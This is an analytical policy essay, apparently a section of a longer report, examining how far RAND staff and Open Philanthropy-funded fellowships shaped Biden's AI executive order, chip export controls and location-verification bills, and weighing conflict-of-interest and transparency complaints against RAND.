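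The GAIN AI Act is a useful test case, although it involves Horizon rather than RAND. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The office did not respond, and no document or witness links the fellow to the text. Banks also had other reasons to act, since national security hawks had long wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China.

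### Alstott's six recommendations and the executive order

Jeff Alstott, the founding director of TASP, made six recommendations in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Senator Ted Cruz later claimed, in a letter to Jason Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order "captures all six". Cruz cited the testimony and the order in a footnote but did not match the recommendations to specific provisions. The table matches them, using Alstott's written testimony and the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

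| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters to the government, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters, with their location and computing power. Planned rules would make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | Partial: no security standard for clusters and no checks on American customers |
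| Make developers of the most powerful models protect them from theft and leaks | Developers report how they protect their models | Partial: a duty to report, with no minimum standard |
| Have independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, with unsafe models possibly held back | Developers report the results of their safety tests | Weak: no independent review and no power to stop a release |
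| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety and security problems | No equivalent in section 4, which covers safety and security | None |
| Make suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial: tied to research funding |
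| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length for danger | The same framework covers the screening of sequences | Partial: no set length, and tied to research funding |

The order therefore covers five of the six subjects in some form but adopts none of the recommendations in full. Cruz was right that the two documents overlap a good deal, but "all six" overstates it. The closest provision in section 4 to a safe harbour is an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which was to advise on matters including incident response. A company would have gained no legal protection by telling the board about a fault.

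Alstott's proposal and the order differ most on independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Assessors would study the risks before training began, test the model at intervals during training and review it again before release. The order required developers to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. A company that reported alarming results could still have released the model without violating the order.

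The weaker text does not mean that the White House rejected RAND's advice, since officials who agreed with all of Alstott's recommendations might still have had to settle for reports. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new legal duties, while a president has to rely on powers Congress has already granted. Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act and the cloud rules on emergency economic powers.

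The clearest match is the threshold of 10^26 operations. Alstott suggested that the security rules could apply to models trained with more than that, and the order used the same figure for its reporting rules until the Commerce Secretary could set a better one. The match suggests RAND's influence, but two groups could have chosen the figure separately. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more than any earlier AI system had used. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the existing models would probably have picked it, because 10^25 might have covered models already on sale and 10^27 might have covered nothing for years.

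The threshold for clusters is quite different. Alstott gave more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example. The order set a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, along with a minimum speed for the network that joins the machines. A leading AI chip in 2023 could do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the calculation is:

- 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

The order's threshold was about ten times higher than Alstott's example, though the exact ratio depends on the chip and the precision of its arithmetic. The order also set a threshold that his testimony did not mention, of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Someone other than Alstott may have chosen these figures, or he may have changed his mind after the hearing.

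### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had worked on the text of Biden's executive order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of that report, RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title when he testified) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) claims that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", but neither the committee's summary nor RAND's own statements support that.

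Before the order came out, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Cruz treated these remarks as an open admission that RAND had helped to draft the order. "Informed" is a weaker claim, since analysts can inform a policy without ever seeing its text. As chief executive, Matheny also had reason to stress to his employees how much their work mattered.

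A RAND spokesperson told Politico for its December 2023 report that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson said that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers", according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The spokesperson's statement that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order is compatible with his remarks at the meeting, because he had spoken about RAND's work, not his own.

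These accounts could all be true. An official might have asked RAND for ideas and received draft paragraphs in reply. The remaining dispute is over how much of the final text RAND wrote and who had the idea first. One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, and that this made it an "influence operation" rather than a source of technical help. Liberty Nation, a political commentary site, repeated the remark.

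The researcher's distinction is good but hard to apply without the drafts. If the White House had already decided to collect reports on large models and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND gave technical help. If RAND first suggested collecting the reports, it helped set the agenda. The public accounts do not show which happened.

### Does the order meet the four conditions?

Alstott's proposals became public 41 days before the order, which is a short time to write an order of this length. If RAND staff were already sending drafts to the White House in September, his testimony and the order could both have come from the same earlier work. The overlap would then be evidence that RAND was involved, but not that the testimony changed anything.

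Politico's report and RAND's own statements link RAND to the text. However, Alstott and Matheny had both left the White House in 2022, and the reporting describes RAND staff who helped from outside. RAND had influence, possibly a lot of it, but nobody carried the proposals into a government job.

The timing also makes the fellowship an unlikely explanation. Open Philanthropy made its first gift for fellowships in April 2023, about six months before Biden signed the order. RAND still had to recruit people, and an early version of the fellowship had a first term of one year, so even a fellow who started on the day of the gift would normally have been at RAND until the following spring. The gift could still have contributed to the order without moving anyone into government, because it also paid for research and some of the unnamed RAND staff who worked on the drafts may have been fellows.

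Other groups wanted similar policies. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published ten days before the order, described several well-funded new organisations, some of which were pressing for limits on the development of advanced models. Most had links to effective altruism, and some shared a funder with RAND, so they were not fully independent of it. At the hearing where Alstott testified, senators also heard from the head of an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the director of Georgetown's CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023).

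Later events give a rough idea of what might have happened without RAND. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and his administration criticised safety rules it saw as burdensome. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the administration was preparing to change course because of national security concerns. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

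Under the voluntary 2026 scheme, developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But in the same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described them as effectively creating a licensing regime. Those controls are closer to Alstott's idea of holding back unsafe models than anything Biden ordered.

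Officials in an administration hostile to the 2023 order thus came to favour some government testing of powerful models, which weakens the claim that Biden's order depended on RAND. The two cases are far from equivalent, because the officials of 2026 could learn from the earlier order and had much more capable models to worry about.

### Chip export controls

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending a listed product to certain countries or customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced sweeping controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first fellowship gift came six months later, so no RAND fellow can have carried the idea for these controls into government.

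The person most closely linked to those controls is Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown academic whom Matheny brought into the White House. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's attempt to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner. His case meets more of the conditions than any involving RAND, because he held a relevant post and there is a published account of his role, but he came from CSET. Matheny may also have worked on the subject before he left the White House in June 2022, in which case he took the experience from government to RAND.

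The evidence linking RAND to later controls is weaker. Matheny's remark that RAND had informed "new export controls" probably refers to the revised chip rules that BIS issued in October 2023. He was in a position to know, but the published quotation does not identify the analysis, the officials who used it or the provisions it affected.

RAND lists the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) among the places its alumni have gone, but none of the alumni known by name worked there. The known fellows who worked on export controls came through Horizon. One, a data scientist at BIS, studied how export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Another did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Washington Examiner. Neither description links the fellow to the wording of a rule.

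The newest rule covers remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip might rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

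Alstott had raised a related problem in 2023, when he proposed identity checks on customers who run very large computations. Biden's order would have required cloud providers to report such customers if they were foreign. The 2026 rule goes further by allowing the government to refuse a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, but names no individual authors. RAND says that some of its alumni have worked at the National Security Council, but it has not said who they are or when they were there. A RAND alumnus could have worked on the rule, though there is no published evidence that one did.

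### The security of model weights

Alstott wanted developers of the most powerful models to follow security procedures during and after training to prevent anyone from stealing or leaking a model's weights. He proposed that the rules cover the people who handle the code and those who run the hardware. Developers often train their models in another company's data centre, and a thief could get in through either company.

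The order required developers to report who owned and held the weights of such models, and what physical and digital protection the weights had. Officials could have used these reports to find the companies with the weakest security, but this provision did not let them order improvements, since the order set no standard to meet.

The White House also took a more open view of published weights than Alstott, who had warned the senators that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The order described both the risks and the "substantial benefits to innovation", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. If RAND staff drafted this part, either they or the White House presented the question as less settled than Alstott had.

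The Commerce Department was responsible for both the reports and the consultation, and none of the RAND alumni known by name held a post there. Sella Nevo's work at RAND on protecting model weights spread through companies instead. RAND says that many leading AI companies use the security standard that came from this work. They did not need a former RAND researcher in government to tell them to adopt it, and they already had a commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing their models.

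### Checking where chips are

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its maker has sold it, for example by timing its replies to a trusted server. The aim is to catch smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this is difficult because chips pass through many companies and countries and BIS has very limited resources.

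In early 2024, before the Chip Security Act, Gabriel Kulp and his colleagues at RAND published a working paper on the broader subject of features built into chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight members introduced it in the House. The House bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

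The proposal therefore came more than a year before the bill. But no RAND alumnus is known to have worked for the bill's sponsors or for the committees that handled it, and no published document links a RAND alumnus to its text.

Many other people wanted location checks. In the same month as the RAND paper, the Center for a New American Security published its own proposal for controls built into chips. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called checks based on signal delay one of the most promising solutions and noted that they had been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly and push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and let smugglers divert many of them.

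Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, also did his own technical work. He discussed the methods with people from Nvidia, who told him the company could implement them. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Its trade association had publicly opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

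The bill's text has changed since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to choose and require one of several methods, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises as well as signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move smuggled chips beforehand.

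The earlier version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. If so, it is easier to link chip companies to a specific change in the bill than to link RAND to any part of it. If the department chose only inspections from the bill's options, companies could comply without any of the hardware features that Kulp studied.

In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was set to join two other chip bills in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of early December 2026, chip export controls remain in force, but Biden's AI order and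 its reporting rules on model weights are no longer in force. Location verification is still only a proposal in Congress.

### Other ways to reach officials

RAND has several ways to give officials a proposal without anyone changing jobs. Testimony is the easiest to trace because it has a date, an author and a published text. Matheny (2023) testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, before the first fellowship gift. The next month he warned lawmakers of "grave risks" from using large AI models to develop cyber and biological weapons or to spread disinformation, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

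Testimony has limited influence. The committee chooses the witnesses and usually hears from several at once. Alstott's written statement also carries a note that its opinions are his own, not those of RAND or its sponsors. A hearing reaches members of Congress, but White House officials wrote the AI order.

Analysis that officials request can reach the people writing a policy before they finish it. RAND describes this channel in the case of the order, and it is the channel with the best evidence. An organisation can also keep using it after an election. A political appointee from RAND would probably have lost the job in January 2025, but RAND's researchers could offer their work to the new administration. RAND told Fox News that much of its recent analysis covers parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including evaluations, secure data centres and biosecurity.

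Officials still have to decide whom to ask, and former colleagues are an obvious choice. Biden's order gave tasks to both of the White House offices where Alstott and Matheny had worked, so RAND's leaders knew from the inside two of the offices most concerned with their proposals. The director of the science office had to write the gene synthesis framework, and the national security adviser helped oversee a separate memorandum on AI. Politico's Brendan Bordelon told Schreckinger that RAND was "still very much embedded" in the way the White House approached AI. Any advantage RAND gained from these ties came from people who had left government, rather than from fellows placed there.

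Private briefings are the hardest to trace. In talks with Representative Foster, Nvidia's staff may have changed what he believed was feasible, and the only public evidence is that he later told a reporter. A RAND briefing could have a similar effect and leave as little evidence. RAND may therefore have had influence in cases where no link has come to light, but the same is true of companies and other think tanks that give briefings.

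In a 2017 speech at an effective altruism forum, long before he led RAND, Matheny said that even people in "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence, and that contractors and think tank experts could influence it from outside, according to Fox News. RAND's spokesperson said that he is interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. The speech shows that he saw the value of government jobs six years before the fellowship began, but in it he did not identify any proposal that a RAND fellow later carried into government.

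An outside adviser may send a paragraph to the White House and never see it again, while an official can attend the meetings, argue over the wording and stay to carry out the policy. Carrying out policy may matter most for junior staff, because Biden's order left many details to agencies, with deadlines from early 2024 to late July 2024 for several of the main tasks on AI safety.

A RAND fellow who started in the spring of 2023 and left after a year could have joined an agency in time for some of that work, such as helping to define which computing clusters companies had to report or writing guidance on testing models. The fellow would have had no part in the order itself but could still have influenced how it was applied. No RAND fellow is publicly known to have done this. To find one, a researcher would need agency staff lists from 2024 and the drafts those offices produced.

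## Do the funding and the moves create a conflict of interest?

A conflict of interest exists when someone's duty to one party could clash with an interest or duty elsewhere, even if nobody has acted badly. By that standard, RAND had one in the autumn of 2023. RAND staff helped with President Biden's AI executive order, and in the weeks before he signed it, Jason Matheny sat on a trust that helps choose the directors of the AI company Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, had also invested in Anthropic. Nobody has published evidence that either tie changed RAND's advice.

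Much of the public criticism goes back to a Politico article about the Horizon fellowship, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). At the time, Horizon was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each hosted a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The article mentions RAND both as a host for Horizon fellows and as a recipient of Open Philanthropy's gifts. Critics have made four main complaints, some of which apply much more to Horizon than to RAND.

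### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Critics say that donors who own part of an AI company should not pay the people who help write the rules that govern it. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended four of Open Philanthropy's six AI gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023, the month of the largest gift. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

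A donor in this position could pick experts who sincerely held views that already suited the company, so it would not have to dictate anything. A former congressional staffer described this method in an interview for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), saying that companies support people whose genuine commitments "happen to line up with theirs" and so don't need to change anyone's mind.

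Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He called Horizon's arrangement "a conflict of interest".

The donors denied any financial motive. Moskovitz pledged to put all returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, said the OpenAI grant was not an equity investment and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing Horizon fellows. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis.

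Moskovitz's pledge removes most of the personal motive but leaves an institutional one, because he has more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and RAND is among the organisations that receive his money. Levine's account of the selection process is also slightly incomplete. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The fellows' later placements do not suggest a partisan scheme, since the Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

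Another defence is that donors often support people who already agree with them. This fits RAND well, since Matheny was warning Congress about AI before the first fellowship gift. The money probably did not change his mind, but it could pay for many more people to work on the problems he and the donor both cared about, which this defence does not address.

Stretton's rule is aimed at people who work in a government office while a donor pays them. RAND fellows do not do this. RAND staff reportedly sent the White House drafts for the AI executive order, which is closer to what he objects to, but they never joined the office they were helping.

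Those drafts also weaken the argument that ethics law protects the public. Federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to people who join an agency, but not to those who advise the White House as RAND employees. The legal safeguards are therefore weakest for outside advice, which is the best-documented form of RAND's influence.

### Matheny's seats at Anthropic and Horizon

In September 2023, Matheny became one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and it was due to elect a majority within four years, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Their job is to make sure the company balances its stockholders' interests against the public's.

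Hiday told Politico in October that RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". A trustee has duties to the trust even without owning shares, so this doesn't address divided loyalty. Matheny left in December 2023. Anthropic said he did so "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

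Nine months later, on 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny a letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, describing him as "one of five members" of the trust. That was out of date. The letter's footnote cites Anthropic's announcement from a year earlier. Cruz could have made the stronger point that Matheny had been a trustee when Biden signed the order.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. The Washington Examiner says he was on its advisory board "at one point". Advisory boards do not usually run an organisation, so Cruz probably overstated the role. It is unclear whether Matheny still held it in September 2024.

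Cruz was right that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risks in 2023, which it did in two gifts. But he was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* confirms that Muehlhauser left the company's board in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. By the time Cruz wrote, neither RAND's president nor Muehlhauser, who had recommended most of the AI gifts to RAND, had a formal role at Anthropic.

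### Present harms and speculative ones

Congress has little time for technology, and lawmakers who spend it on the risk of human extinction may never get to the harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that these harms include biased systems, misinformation, weaker copyright protection and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought lawmakers might get only "one shot" at AI before moving on. He also asked how likely the predicted disasters were and what the predictions were based on.

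This complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even a sincere and accurate warning can crowd out other subjects. There is some sign that RAND's warnings had an effect. After hearing Alstott and the other witnesses in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Hiday replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. RAND as a whole does so. In an April 2024 paper on how generative AI could spread false information, it suggested that the government consider basic requirements for content moderation. Cruz attacked RAND for this paper on misinformation, one of the present harms that Raji feared Washington would neglect.

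The defence is weaker for RAND's AI centre. None of the researchers named in public biographies there lists privacy, bias or copyright as a main subject. A centre for AI and national security would probably look much the same without Open Philanthropy, but the donors to RAND's centre helped decide that RAND would have a large one.

Biden's order addressed present harms as well as the safety rules in section 4, with sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Fear of advanced AI also weakened in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems in 2023 and wanted regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he wanted to know exactly what the threat was before legislating, according to a Politico report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

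The line between present and speculative harm has also moved since 2023, when critics could call AI-enabled cyberattacks a distant worry. In June 2026, President Trump, who opposed most AI regulation, signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models (Brennan Center, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). This change supports RAND's early attention to AI misuse, but it does not settle whether AI systems might one day escape human control or whether Congress gave the other harms enough time.

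### Rules that favour large companies

Critics worry most about the proposal for licensing, which would require a company to get the government's permission to develop or release an advanced model. Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with this and that it would entrench existing monopolies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Matheny had both urged Congress to adopt licensing, and Alstott had circulated his own detailed proposal.

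Suppose a licence costs a company $5 million in testing, security and legal fees. This adds 0.5% to the cost for a developer spending $1 billion on training a model, and 25% for one spending $20 million. A large company might welcome a licensing requirement despite the expense, because it raises smaller rivals' costs by a larger proportion.

Levine answered that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so they would burden "companies that already have vast resources" and spare start-ups. In the example, if models costing less than $100 million were exempt, the smaller developer would pay nothing. It would pay for a licence only when it tried to compete with the most powerful models, and by then training would cost it far more than the licence. Biden's order took roughly this approach, though without a licensing system. Its main reporting rules for models applied only above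 a very high threshold of computing power.

Some AI companies have opposed strict rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". IBM and Meta led a lobbying campaign against strict regulation of advanced AI, which Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

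Scholars call the broader danger regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked the experts what capture might look like and how companies were trying to shape policy.

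Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether AI policy was being used to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not think industry had captured US AI policy, but they worried about its influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they pointed to agenda-setting, meaning the power to decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss.

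Kevin Wei, the study's first author, was a RAND fellow at the time and conducted the interviews, and a RAND committee approved the research plan. The other three authors were at Harvard. The study's main finding is convenient for RAND, whose leaders had called for stricter rules. The researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, so the sample may lean towards their own circles, though it included an AI ethics researcher and congressional staff. The results show what 17 groups or individuals thought in early 2024, when hardly any AI rules were in force.

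Other researchers also see companies as the main source of the problem. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, set out to map industry interference and government complicity. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives more support to Raji's fear. It argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose the public to capture, because they need expertise that the dominant companies supply.

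This applies to RAND only if Open Philanthropy counts as industry. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, but its main funder invested in an AI company. Even if it counts, critics would have to show that the policies RAND supported harmed the public and helped Anthropic or OpenAI. The order required both companies to report to the government, and no published evidence shows that it shut out a competitor.

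### Who can see who pays whom

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the source of the money. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Disclosure would matter even if every fellow were independent, because officials can discount advice only if they know who is behind it.

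Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That word goes too far, since Politico found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. But Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

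Alstott's licensing proposal is the clearest case of secrecy involving RAND. On 19 April 2023 he emailed it to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report". He also asked them to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the proposal kept private because it was not yet final.

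Forty congressional offices or staffers could have acted on this draft while the public had no chance to respond. Think tanks often circulate drafts privately, and comments from people who disagree can improve them. Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in the same month, although Hiday said the money did not influence RAND's recommendations.

In July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the transparency complaint in letters to the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April the White House had announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. In his letter to Commerce, Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested that the agencies had borrowed people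 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

Cruz had a reason to ask. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used these assignments, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*. The GAO also saw advantages in the programme. Cruz's inference from the hiring figures was weaker, because existing employees could have taken on the extra tasks, as he noted himself. He treated Moskovitz's support for fellows as proof that large technology companies were shaping policy "from the inside", though Moskovitz is a donor and investor who does not run an AI company.

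Cruz asked Commerce for the title, office, duties and written agreement of each person it had borrowed, and wanted a reply by 15 July. His staff had already asked the department about the matter without getting an answer. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he said agencies could use such staff with "zero transparency". No published reply from any of the four agencies is known. If the National Science Foundation received the same questions, a full answer would have shown whether Alstott had already started his role there.

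In his September letter, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order. He also asked for a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021, and the names of staff in several categories. These included people RAND had hired from the federal government since Biden signed the order, but not people who had left RAND for government jobs. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports five requests in all, including one for a list of meetings.

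Searches found no published reply from RAND, though it may have answered privately. Cruz was then in the Senate minority and could not issue a subpoena on his own. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order. No findings from the inquiry have become public since.

Of the four complaints, this one fits RAND best. RAND names its larger donors, and the main gifts to its AI work are public, but it does not publish the names of all its fellows, the jobs they took afterwards or the names of everyone who worked on the drafts for the White House. Horizon has published its fellows' names and placements.

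### The shortage of technical staff

Supporters and critics of these programmes agree that Washington has too few people who understand AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. He and Levine also pointed to other groups that fund technical fellows in Congress, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

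In 2023, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. If donors stopped paying for fellows and think tank research, congressional offices would still need advice, and much of it would come from companies. The government's shortage of expertise has probably not eased since 2023. The Brennan Center wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration's gutting of agencies had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

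This defence helps Horizon more than RAND, because Horizon can name people who filled gaps in particular offices, while no named RAND fellow is known to have done so. It does help explain why White House officials might have asked RAND for drafts. But the shortage of experts makes outside help riskier as well as more useful, because an office without experts will struggle to notice when a draft is one-sided.

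Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government, creating independent funding and strengthening transparency and ethics rules. One former congressional staffer told them that technical staff can make Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme rules. If that is right, a programme that sends more experts to Washington may sometimes moderate the policies its donors want.

### The attacks of 2026

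In September 2026 the Trump administration publicly criticized effective altruism. Several AI leaders had just called for slower development because of catastrophic risks, and Trump responded by calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would weaken the United States against its rivals.

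*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the posts belonged to a wider campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies also attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Time magazine had found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist.

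Writers on the left attacked effective altruism in the same weeks for quite different reasons. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained of. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

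Sacks's complaint is in tension with the one about large companies. He thinks safety rules would hold American AI companies back, while Raji feared they would protect the leading ones. Both could be right if a rule slowed the whole industry and hurt small companies most, and Cruz made roughly that argument about Biden's order. But even if a rule is costly, that doesn't show that a donor profits from it.

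Scribner's account of the attacks does not mention RAND, and the attacks add no evidence about its fellowships. But they put RAND in an awkward position, because the Defense Department is one of its main clients and most of its revenue comes from federal agencies. If funding does influence research, RAND as a whole has more reason to please the government than to please Open Philanthropy, and officials who call AI risk a hoax might prefer to hear less about it. RAND's AI centre depends more on donors, so its researchers could face more pressure to please them instead.

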